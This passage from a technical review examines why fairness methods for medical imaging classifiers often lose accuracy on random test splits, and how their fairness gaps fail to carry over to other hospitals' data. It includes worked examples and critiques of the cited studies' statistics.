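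Near-zero training error does occur in medical imaging. In *FairTune*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) trained a large pretrained network on PAPILA, the small set of retinal photographs from MEDFAIR. The network ranked the training images perfectly in both patient groups, and the gap between the groups appeared only on validation images. But many developers stop training early to prevent such a close fit, as in both medical imaging benchmarks. The X-ray networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had probably not fitted all the noisy labels, so the penalties still had training errors to act on. The losses in that experiment probably need another explanation, such as the compression of scores.

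Dutt and colleagues also tested a remedy that follows from the argument, which was to limit overfitting by updating only some parts of the pretrained network. They chose the parts that gave the highest worst-group AUC on validation images. Over 14 dataset-attribute pairs, mean worst-group AUC on test images was 83.1, compared with 76.7 when they updated the whole network. When they chose the parts by overall AUC instead, on five of the seven datasets, they got about three quarters of the gain, so most of the improvement came from less overfitting and did not require a fairness target. On one skin dataset, the search took 48 hours of GPU time, compared with 14 for the tuned baseline.

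Any method that relies on held-out data is weakest when the dataset is small. MEDFAIR's validation set for PAPILA has about 42 photographs, too few to show reliably which group the model serves worse. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) warns that a network can overfit a fairness constraint even when the constraint is applied to held-out data.

Synthetic medical images have produced larger gains than synthetic faces. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, on microscope slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. In one skin experiment, the training set had at most 100 images from the under-represented sex. Adding synthetic images raised sensitivity to high-risk conditions by 27% relative to the baseline on in-distribution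 tests. The skin labels combined several experts' opinions, so the data also included disagreement between labels.

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining on synthetic X-rays also raised AUC for all eight groups defined by sex and age on each of four datasets. The quality of the generator matters, though. In *FairGen* (2026), images from the general-purpose generator Stable Diffusion narrowed the equal opportunity gap from 0.61 to 0.43 on chest X-rays but widened it from 7.56 to 8.19 on skin photographs.

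Adding synthetic images may fail when real images are scarcest. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested 40,000 synthetic scan slices, balanced across ten groups defined by sex and age. Adding them to 40,000 real slices raised the worst group's score from 0.17 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but adding them to only 500 real slices made the classifier worse. On microscope slides, however, Ktena and colleagues found that synthetic images helped most when labelled examples were few. Their generator had also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled image patches, which a hospital with a small scan collection would not have.

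## Random test splits and bias already in the data

Most of the evaluations so far split one dataset at random into training and test images. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue that this choice alone could explain many of the losses. If the data link group membership to the diagnosis, a random split puts the same link into both parts. A model that exploits the link scores better on the test images, and a method that removes the link loses that advantage. Jones and colleagues presented a proof of this for fair representation learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They offered it as an explanation for the results of MEDFAIR and of the studies of chest X-rays, hospital records and face photographs. The proof gives a good reason why such methods should not help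 on a random split, but it does not show that every group has to do worse.

### Three sources of dataset bias

Jones and colleagues divide the contents of an image into two parts. The disease causes some features, such as the look of a skin lesion, which they call $X_Z$. Other features reveal the patient's group, such as the colour of the surrounding skin, and these are $X_A$. A dataset is unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label Y once the disease features are known:

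$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

All other datasets have dataset bias. Even a perfect model would reproduce it, because the bias is in the data, not the training. The definition applies whether or not the link is unjust. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways the link can arise in medical imaging, each with one example that a developer should correct and one that they should keep.

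| Source | What differs between groups | Example to correct | Example to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the same disease looks | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, so their disease looks more advanced | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Unequal access to dermatology clinics changes which patients of each race enter the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people |
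| Annotation | How similar patients are labelled | A program labels X-rays from written reports and makes more mistakes in one language | Doctors consider age when they decide whether a CT scan shows osteoporosis |

A developer cannot tell from the data alone whether a link belongs in the third column or the fourth. *No Fair Lunch* suggests imagining an unbiased hospital and asking whether the link would still exist there. Older people would still have more Alzheimer's disease, so removing age from the features would only make diagnoses worse. But better access to clinics would change how common skin cancer appears to be in each racial group. The remedy also depends on the source of the bias. More data from under-represented patients can correct a difference in prevalence, while inconsistent labels may require relabeling the images.

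The public datasets probably contain several of these biases at once. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, disease prevalence and the reliability of "no finding" labels both differ between age groups.

### Why removing group information cannot help

Fair representation learning is meant to remove everything that identifies the group and keep everything else that helps the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues call the first aim effectiveness and the second harmlessness, and define both using mutual information (I), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

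A method is effective if ordinary training would have put group information into the model's features R, and the method takes it out:

$$I(A; R_{\text{ERM}}) > I(A; R_{\text{fair}}) = 0$$

It is harmless if, on the test data, its features are as informative about the label as the whole image:

$$I(Y; R_{\text{fair}}) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)$$

The proof then takes three steps.

1. A well-trained ERM model keeps whatever helps to predict the training labels and ignores the rest. If it kept group features, they must have improved its predictions beyond what the disease features allowed. An effective method therefore needs biased training data.
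2. The information in the whole image is the sum of two parts, $I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_Z)$. A fair representation uses only the disease features, so it can supply the first part at most. It is harmless only if the second part is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
3. A random split gives the training and test data the same distribution. That distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased, so no method can be both effective and harmless.

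Either ERM was not using group membership, so the fairness method has nothing to remove, or ERM was using it to make better predictions on this kind of data.

One claim in the second step is too strong, because a representation can use group features without revealing anything about the group. Suppose a disease makes tissue darker in group A and brighter in group B, and is equally common and equally easy to see in both. A network could use the group features to interpret brightness, then pass on only "normal" or "abnormal". Each result would be equally common in both groups, and no information about the disease would be lost. If the group could be predicted from ERM's features, a method that produced this representation would remove the group information without reducing accuracy on a random split.

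When prevalence differs between groups, features can't be made independent of the group without losing information about the disease, at least when the image reveals the group. Features that kept all of that information would determine each patient's true risk. Since the average risk is higher in one group, they would also reveal something about the group. Smola and Smola (2026) prove a stronger result for this case in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If features are independent of the group both overall and among patients with the same true label, they carry no information about the disease.

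### An example with unequal prevalence

Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease. In both groups, one sign on the image appears in 70% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones.

Out of 1,000 patients in group A, 620 have the sign, and 560 of those are ill. The other 380 lack the sign, but 240 of them are ill too, so the best guess is "ill" with or without the sign. In group B, 380 patients have the sign and only 140 of them are ill, so the best guess is "healthy" for everyone. A model that can tell the groups apart will therefore ignore the sign, call everyone in group A ill and everyone in group B healthy, and be right 80% of the time in each group.

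A model that uses only the sign is right 70% of the time in each group. Its true positive rate is 70% and its false positive rate is 30% in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. On a random split, its accuracy is ten points lower in each group, which looks like a clear loss for both.

Now suppose both models go to a hospital where half of each group has the disease.

| Model | Accuracy on a random split (A / B) | Accuracy at 50% prevalence (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) |
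|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group | 80% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% |
| Uses only the sign | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |

The first model does no better than chance there, while the second performs as before. Few clinics would want a model that misses every ill patient in group B, even though it is more accurate on the random split.

Full independence from the group would lower accuracy by more than ten points. The sign appears in 62% of group A and 38% of group B, so it is a clue to the group. If the features contain only the sign, the method has to discard it and guess. A clinic that knew each patient's group could do somewhat better by overruling the sign for 19% of the group A patients who have it and 19% of the group B patients who lack it. It would then call exactly half of each group ill, with 60% accuracy in both groups.

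The example also shows a weakness in the explanation. Losing information about prevalence lowers accuracy and worsens calibration, but it need not lower the AUC within any group, which is what MEDFAIR and the chest X-ray benchmark mainly measured. If the first model reports risks instead of decisions, its scores are 90% with the sign and 63% without it in group A, and 37% and 10% in group B. Within each group, these scores rank patients exactly as the sign does, so both models have an AUC of 0.70 in both groups. A fall in AUC must have another cause, such as a difference in presentation or annotation, or damage done by the training method. Broad age groups could also be a cause, because age still helps to rank an 85-year-old above a 62-year-old among patients over 60, and a method that hides age may lose that information.

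### How large the loss has to be

Jones and colleagues prove that there is a loss but give no size for it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, had earlier found a minimum for classifiers that give both groups the same share of positive results:

$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \geq |p_A - p_B|$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' disease rates. The reason is simple. If a classifier calls a share q of both groups ill, it must be wrong about at least |0.8 − q| of group A and |q − 0.2| of group B in the example above. These add up to at least 0.6, so one group must have an error rate of 30% or more. The true cost can be higher, as in the clinic with 60% accuracy, whose two error rates add up to 0.8.

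This limit hardly matters for race in MIMIC-CXR. The shares of Black and white patients labeled "no finding" differ by 9.7 percentage points, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 9.7%. A classifier with 80% accuracy in each group has error rates that add up to 40%. The limit matters more for age, where the shares for the youngest and oldest bands differ by 40.5 points, so at least one band must have an error rate above 20%.

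Smola and Smola extend this to methods that remove only part of the group information. For yes-or-no decisions, their limit in each group is

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \leq \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_A - p_B|}$$

Here ε is the difference between the groups' shares of positive results, and ρ is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. The sign in the example has a TPR minus FPR of 0.4, so ε and ρ must total at least 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is the difference between 62% and 38%. For race in the X-ray data, a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% needs a sum of only about 0.06. These limits therefore did not force the large drops in AUC that Zhang and colleagues saw when they penalised differences between racial groups.

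Existing methods often lose more than they have to. Smola and Smola tested three ways of learning fair features on income and criminal justice records, and most of the resulting models kept far less information about the outcome than the limit allows. They also calculated the best decision rule that gives the groups exactly equal error rates, using partly random thresholds for each group. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, that rule made only one group worse off, the one whose outcomes were easier to predict. Well-chosen thresholds would therefore have produced levelling down on these data rather than a loss for all groups.

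### How easily an image reveals the group

A model can treat groups differently only if it can tell them apart. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how well models can do this by training networks to predict the patient's group instead of the disease. They used five of MEDFAIR's datasets, with two groups for each attribute, and averaged the AUC over ten random seeds.

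| Dataset | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs) | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Chest X-rays reveal all three attributes, while retinal photographs say little about sex. This subgroup separability matters because a model's prediction for an image x is a weighted average over the groups the patient might belong to:

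$$P(Y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(Y \mid x, a)\, P(a \mid x)$$

Suppose doctors missed the diagnosis in a quarter of the ill patients in group B, so the data labels them healthy, and the groups are otherwise alike and equally large. For a group B patient whose risk should be 60%, a model that recognises the group predicts 45%, which is below a threshold of 50%. A model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts 52.5% for such patients in both groups, so they stay above the threshold. With low separability, the bias therefore lowers the predicted risk in both groups, and comparing the groups will not reveal it.

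Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. Where separability (how well a model can identify a patient's group from the image) was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group than in the other, which was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where men also lost accuracy although only women had false labels. Models trained on the altered data also stored more information about the group when the images contained more of it. Models trained on the original data showed no significant pattern of this kind, which suggests that they relied on that information less.

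Results from mammograms are similar. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue. They grouped patients by the scanner's manufacturer, which the network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they falsely labelled as "not dense" 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. Mislabelling Fujifilm patients, whose scans made up 2.7% of the images, lowered that group's true positive rate from 0.923 to 0.750 but hardly changed the rate for Hologic, which made up 89%. When they mislabelled patients in one of three randomly assigned groups, all three groups kept nearly the same rate.

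### Training with planted bias

Jones and colleagues used the same eleven dataset-attribute pairs to test fair representation learning directly. They mainly tested LNL, one of the adversarial methods in MEDFAIR, and repeated the comparison with CFair. They trained models with LNL, CFair and ERM on four versions of each dataset, using five random seeds, for 660 training runs in total.

One version was the original data. In each of the others, Jones and colleagues planted one bias among the diseased patients of one group, which they treated as the disadvantaged group:

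- For presentation bias, they blurred half of these patients' images.
- For prevalence bias, they removed half of these patients from the dataset.
- For annotation bias, they labelled half of these patients as healthy.

They made the methods strong enough that the second network could predict the group no better than by always guessing the larger one. This avoids a possible problem in MEDFAIR, whose selection rule may have favoured versions that removed very little information about the group.

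With the original data and a random split, accuracy was lower than ERM's or close to it for both groups in all eleven pairs, which is consistent with the proof. But the largest losses came where separability was lowest, which the proof does not predict. If an image contains little information about the group, ERM can gain little from using it, so removing it should barely reduce accuracy. Jones and colleagues suggest that group and disease features overlap more in such images, so the method removes both.

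The models were trained on data with planted bias and tested on data without it. Accuracy for the disadvantaged group improved mainly under presentation bias in datasets with high separability, and it improved little under the other two types of bias. When separability was low, both groups lost accuracy under every type of bias. The link between separability and the change in accuracy was statistically significant. The results for CFair showed the same trends.

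The methods may have succeeded on presentation bias partly because of how the researchers planted it. Only diseased patients in one group had blurred images, so blur was evidence of both disease and group membership. Hiding the group therefore strongly encourages a model to ignore blur, which is what the sharp test images require. Real differences in presentation may be harder to separate from the disease. *No Fair Lunch* had predicted that these methods would suit prevalence bias, and it doubted that they could correct unfair presentation bias in general. The planted prevalence bias was also milder than the one in the example above. If 40% of a group is ill and half of those patients are removed, the rate falls only to 25%.

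The effect of separability is also hard to distinguish from the effects of image type and number of images. All six pairs above 0.9 come from two chest X-ray collections with more than 220,000 images each, while the five below it come from skin and eye datasets with 420 to about 16,000 images. The removal term had the same weight in every case, and a weight that suits a large X-ray dataset could easily be too high for PAPILA. Varying the separability within one dataset, as Stanley and colleagues did with their random groups, would be a better test.

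### How far the explanation goes

The first experiment has a more basic problem, because it treats the original datasets as unbiased. According to the proof, ERM uses no group information on unbiased data, and a fair representation doesn't reduce performance. If the datasets were unbiased, the losses that Jones and colleagues observed must therefore have come from imperfect training. But they write that real datasets usually contain some bias, in which case the losses could have come from the mechanism in the proof. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

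The proof also assumes ideal learning from unlimited data. With few images, ERM may learn group features that are useless even on the training distribution, and a method that prevents this could help. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters for large networks trained on large datasets. It could matter for PAPILA, which has 420 photographs. In some MEDFAIR cases, AUC rose for both groups. This could not happen under ideal learning when the image reveals the group, although chance probably explains many of these cases.

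Harmlessness concerns information about all patients together, so a method violates it even if only one group is worse off. When the image reveals the group, an ideal ERM model already makes the best possible prediction for every patient, so no other method can improve either group. Another method need not make both groups worse, however, and in Smola and Smola's experiments only one group got worse.

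The proof does not cover resampling, GroupDRO, SWAD or separate thresholds, since none of them tries to remove group information from the features. It also does not strictly cover the penalties in the chest X-ray benchmark, which compared patients with the same true label. That condition is weaker than the full independence in the theorem, but the model that uses only the sign shows that it can also lower accuracy, and Jones and colleagues expect similar results for it. Random splits are therefore a good explanation for some of MEDFAIR's results but only a partial one for the results of the other studies.

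A separate analysis supports the view that a good model should not be expected to have equal error rates across groups. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six ways groups can differ. An ideal model automatically had equal true and false positive rates in only one of them, where the disease looked the same in every group and differed only in prevalence, and only if the model did not use group membership, as in the example with the sign. In five of the six, including that one, knowing the group should improve predictions.

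Jones and colleagues warn against using fair representation learning "blindly", and specifically against using it when the model will be applied to the same kind of data it was trained on. That advice is sound even though the proof is incomplete. A hospital whose patients, scanners and labelling habits match the training data has no reason to expect better accuracy from removing group information from the model's representations. The loss of accuracy may sometimes be small enough to accept, however. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for instance, reports much smaller gaps between groups with diagnostic performance largely preserved.

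### When the test labels share the bias

A random split also carries faulty labels into the test set, where a model gets credit for reproducing them, whatever method trained it.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, show how misleading faulty test labels can be. Their networks drew outlines on face photographs, and the researchers shrank the correct outlines for a share of the women. When that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the faulty outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones. Anyone who had only the faulty outlines would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

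When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, three methods that made the groups' features more alike did no better than ERM. The true gap was 6.7 points with adversarial training, 6.3 and 5.5 with the other two, and 5.5 with ERM. Parikh and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.5 points by keeping the group information. Their network learned how annotators had drawn each group's outlines, then drew every outline in the style of the group with the better labels. Average overlap with the correct outlines also rose, from 93.1% to 96.8%. The method requires knowing which group has the better labels, and it can't help if all the labels are poor.

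Biased labels can do harm even after training, when a developer uses them to choose the threshold. Stanley and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 10% on the validation images. After they mislabelled patients in the Hologic group, a threshold chosen with correct validation labels gave that group a true positive rate of 0.898, close to the 0.915 of a model trained on clean data. The same network had a rate of 0.518 when the threshold was chosen using labels with the same bias. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from the threshold, and correcting the validation labels alone would have prevented it.

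### Choosing the population that matters

Jones and Glocker (2025) bring this work together in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, an excerpt from Jones's doctoral thesis. Their main proposal is to treat every fairness problem as a distribution shift. The developer first draws a diagram of how group, disease, image and label influence one another. An expert in the field then marks the unfair links. The fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without those links, even if no such data exist yet.

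This gives a different goal from equal performance. If a disease is harder to see in one group for biological reasons, the fairest model may still perform worse for that group. The diagram also commits the developer to claims that others can dispute, such as "this difference in prevalence comes from referral policy". A penalty on the gap between groups relies on a similar but unstated assumption. However, experts may disagree about the diagram, and the images usually cannot resolve the disagreement.

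Testing a method this way requires biased training data and unbiased test data. Jones and colleagues point out that such pairs are rare, and that anyone with an unbiased dataset could train on it instead. These problems are less serious because a test set can be much smaller than a training set. A hospital might persuade its radiologists to carefully relabel 1,000 images, which would be far too few to train a large network but enough to reveal a large difference between two existing models.

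## Testing the corrected model at another hospital

A second hospital is a harder test than a random split, because its patients, scanners and labelling habits can all differ from those in the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of chest X-ray models and tested them on images from the original hospital and from elsewhere. At the original hospital, several methods narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss of AUC, which is strong evidence that bias mitigation doesn't always reduce accuracy. The models with the smallest gaps at the original hospital were often not the fairest when tested on images from elsewhere.

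### Training 3,456 models

Yang and colleagues trained most of the models on MIMIC-CXR. The external images came from CheXpert; the NIH collection and SIIM, both from Bethesda, Maryland; PadChest, from Alicante, Spain; and VinDr, from Hanoi. The researchers also ran smaller experiments on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye photographs.

Each model predicted one of four labels: "no finding", pneumothorax, effusion (fluid around the lungs) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. The six training methods were ERM, resampling, GroupDRO, a form of weight averaging, and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. Of these two, only CDANN takes the true label into account. Training each combination of label, attribute and method with 12 settings, and three random seeds per setting, produced 3,456 models.

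The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the rate of missed disease, which is the false positive rate for "no finding" and the false negative rate for the other labels. Closing this gap is a weaker requirement than equalised odds, because the other error rate can still differ between the groups. For age, the groups were patients aged 18–40 and those over 80.

### Predicting the group from the model's features

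A model encodes an attribute if the attribute can be predicted from the model's internal features better than chance. Yang and colleagues froze each trained disease model and fitted a linear classifier to predict the patient's group from the model's last layer of features. They measured encoding by the classifier's AUC. The ERM models encoded all four attributes.

Models that encoded more demographic information also tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" models, 0.71 for race in the effusion models and 0.59 for sex in the pneumothorax models. Differences in encoding therefore accounted for between one third and two thirds of the variation in these gaps.

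A correlation across models doesn't show that encoding causes the gap. An adversarial method that reduces encoding can also push all the scores closer together, which could shrink the gap by itself. Askari and Golnari came closer to a causal test by erasing demographic information from the features of two pretrained networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. On CheXpert, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. AUC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

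So the encoded age information seems to contribute to the age gap. But RAD-DINO encoded age more strongly than BiomedCLIP and had a smaller gap before erasure. Erasure also put patients over 80 at a disadvantage in BiomedCLIP. Their underdiagnosis rate went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it.

### Little loss of AUC on the original data

When ERM models predicted cardiomegaly in MIMIC-CXR, their rates of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed this gap with similar overall AUC. The result also held for worst-group AUC and for other combinations of disease and attribute. In another experiment with 14 labels per model, ERM had the best overall AUC, but DANN and CDANN had smaller gaps and nearly the same AUC.

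If worst-group AUC does not fall, the group that was worst served under ERM has not lost, so not every group has lost. A better-served group could still have lost a few points. Yang and colleagues present these results as plots of overall and worst-group AUC, which don't show whether this happened.

These results differ sharply from those of the earlier chest X-ray benchmark, even though Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on both studies. Much of the difference probably comes from the fairness targets. The earlier penalties forced the groups' scores to match for both sick and healthy patients, whereas here a model only had to equalise one error rate at one threshold, which is possible without changing how it ranks patients. Yang and colleagues also looked for the smallest gap that any model reached at each level of AUC. Picking the best of many models this way makes it look somewhat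 better than it is, because some of its advantage is luck.

The correction came with worse results on other measures. For "no finding", models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores for both "no finding" and effusion.

### The same models on other hospitals' data

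A model's AUC on MIMIC-CXR was a good guide to its AUC elsewhere, but its fairness gap was a poor guide to its gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues correlated the gaps on MIMIC-CXR with the external gaps for 16 combinations of label and attribute. Five correlations were negative, and three were positive but below 0.5. For effusion and age the correlation was 0.98, so models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere. For pneumothorax and combined sex and race it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger ones elsewhere.

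MEDFAIR's tests on a second dataset were too few to show whether any method beat ERM, so this is much better evidence about transfer. But CheXpert is the only external dataset that records race, so every external result for race comes from one hospital.

The age results have a different problem, because Yang and colleagues merged the five external datasets for this analysis. By their figures, the NIH collection supplies about 40% of the merged images of patients aged 18–40 but about 1% of the images of patients over 80. If a model does badly on NIH images for any reason, the result will look like an age gap. Pooling had a large effect in Lotfinia and colleagues' study, where combining all test patients raised the median race gap in false positive rate to 21 percentage points, from 12 and 6 within single hospitals.

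### Why the gap changes when the model does not

Yang and colleagues break the gap at a new hospital into three parts:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

Here $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes in group A's and group B's error rates between the two hospitals. In the paper's example, an ERM model was trained to predict "no finding" at Stanford and then tested on the Boston images. At Stanford, its underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Making the model fairer at Stanford could hardly have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to remove.

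The formula is bookkeeping and does not say why the two groups' error rates changed by different amounts. One possible reason is that the model learned a link between group and disease that is weaker or stronger at the new hospital. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, the preprint of the study, lists how common each label is in each group:

| Label | Groups compared | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
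|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 18–40 / over 80 | 64.0% / 23.3% | 20.5% / 3.7% |
| Pneumothorax | 18–40 / over 80 | 3.6% / 3.0% | 12.5% / 5.0% |
| Effusion | Black / white | 13.4% / 24.0% | 31.7% / 39.4% |

At Stanford, young adults are two and a half times as likely as patients over 80 to have the pneumothorax label, so a model trained there can use age to help predict it. Age is of little use for that prediction in Boston. Differences in prevalence don't fully explain the gaps between groups, however. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced a test set so that disease rates were the same in every combination of age and race, significant gaps remained.

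A gap can also change when both groups' scores shift by the same amount at the new hospital. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve in each group, group B's curve is 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the threshold is one standard deviation above group A's mean. The false positive rates are 15.9% and 21.2%, a gap of 5.3 points. If a different scanner lowers every score by one standard deviation, the rates become 2.3% and 3.6%, and the gap shrinks to 1.3 points even though the model is no fairer than before. If sick patients' scores fall by the same amount, the model also misses far more disease.

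The threshold may also change between hospitals. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score separately for each dataset, and that threshold depends on how common the label is. "No finding" applies to 39.8% of their MIMIC-CXR images and 10.0% of their CheXpert images. Lotfinia and colleagues kept both the model and the threshold fixed, and their race gaps still differed between the same two hospitals, so a change in threshold can't be the only reason the gaps differ.

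### Choosing a model without seeing the new hospital

A developer usually has to pick a model before seeing any data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that need only the original data. They first discarded models whose overall AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models, and compared that model's gap on the external data with the smallest gap that any candidate achieved. They did this for 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute.

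Two rules that picked the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller average gaps on external data than picking the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap on external data. This fits the theory that removing group information can help when the test data lack a link present in the training data.

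The statistics make this result look more certain than it is. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the difference between the least-encoding rule and the smallest-gap rule. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the test must have treated random resamples of the data as separate observations. The 42 results are not independent either, since 16 come from CheXpert. Some results also rest on very few patients. VinDr has about 44 images with pneumothorax, of which perhaps two show patients over 80.

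A more serious limitation is that the comparison measures only the gap between groups. If the best AUC is 0.85, the 5% allowance admits models down to about 0.81, a larger drop than most of those in MEDFAIR's chest X-ray results. A model could therefore rank first by doing worse for one group without doing better for another. External error rates for each group would show whether the models that encode the least demographic information were more accurate for any group, and a developer should want to see those rates before adopting the rule.

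In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients and to train their own model when they have enough data.

### Replies and later external tests

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) challenge the advice to prefer models that encode less demographic information. They argue that an accurate model cannot avoid encoding some when disease rates differ between groups. They distinguish two goals. One is to give the features the same distribution in every group, as DANN tries to do. The other, closer to CDANN, is to do so only among patients with the same true label.

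They tested both on CheXpert after removing half of the women with the disease:

| Label | Training | AUC | Error-rate gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | ERM | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Same features in both sexes | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Same features within each label | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | ERM | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Same features in both sexes | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
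| | Same features within each label | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Like Yang and colleagues, they found more equal error rates but slightly lower AUC and worse calibration between groups. Matching within each label did better on every fairness measure in the table.

Matching the features of women and men separately among sick and healthy patients should also work at some other hospitals. If sick women and sick men have the same distribution of features, and healthy women and men do too, their error rates stay equal when the number of sick women changes. Matching all women to all men depends on the original mix of sick and healthy patients, so it fails when the mix changes. Parikh and colleagues proved this for cases where the disease looks the same at both hospitals and confirmed it on tabular data.

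DANN did best in the external X-ray tests, although by that argument CDANN should have carried over better. Perhaps the hospitals differed in more than prevalence. Parikh and colleagues suggest another explanation: earlier methods may have helped because they failed to remove all the group information and so mildly reduced overfitting. Nobody has yet tested the two explanations against each other on external images.

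Other external tests give mixed results. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray network with boosted decision trees and trained these on CheXpert images, repeatedly adding the images the model was least sure about. They report that this reduced the gaps for sex, age and race on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR while preserving overall performance. But they measured these gaps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with prevalence even when the model ranks patients equally well. In their CheXpert data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients have cardiomegaly, so part of the race gap is due to prevalence rather than the quality of the model.

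*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) concerns networks that outline the heart on MRI scans. Oversampling narrowed the performance gap between ethnic groups on the original data. On external scans, where the baseline had no significant gap, oversampling neither narrowed it nor improved performance. Cropping the scans to the heart worked better and raised external performance for both groups. Earlier work had traced most of the difference between the groups' scans to areas outside the heart, so cropping removed a known cause of the gap. Ktena and colleagues report that their synthetic images helped under-represented groups most on data outside the training distribution.

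Such tests are still rare in fetal ultrasound. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Of these, 27 tested a model on data from another centre, 11 compared its performance across groups of mothers, and none validated a bias mitigation method prospectively.

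## Known and unknown sources of bias

The heart MRI networks described above improved at a second hospital after researchers worked out which part of the scan was causing the gap. Jones and Glocker argue that each source of bias may need its own remedy, and experiments with planted bias support this. The evidence from real scans is encouraging but much weaker, because no study has separated the benefit of knowing the cause from the effects of the study's other changes.

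### An unexplained gap in retinal photographs

Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, trained a network to detect high blood pressure from 80,966 photographs of the right retina. The photographs came from 78,346 people in UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British adults. The network had an AUC of 0.71 and an accuracy of 73%, which is no better than the accuracy of labelling everyone as having high blood pressure, because about three quarters of the people met the study's definition of it.

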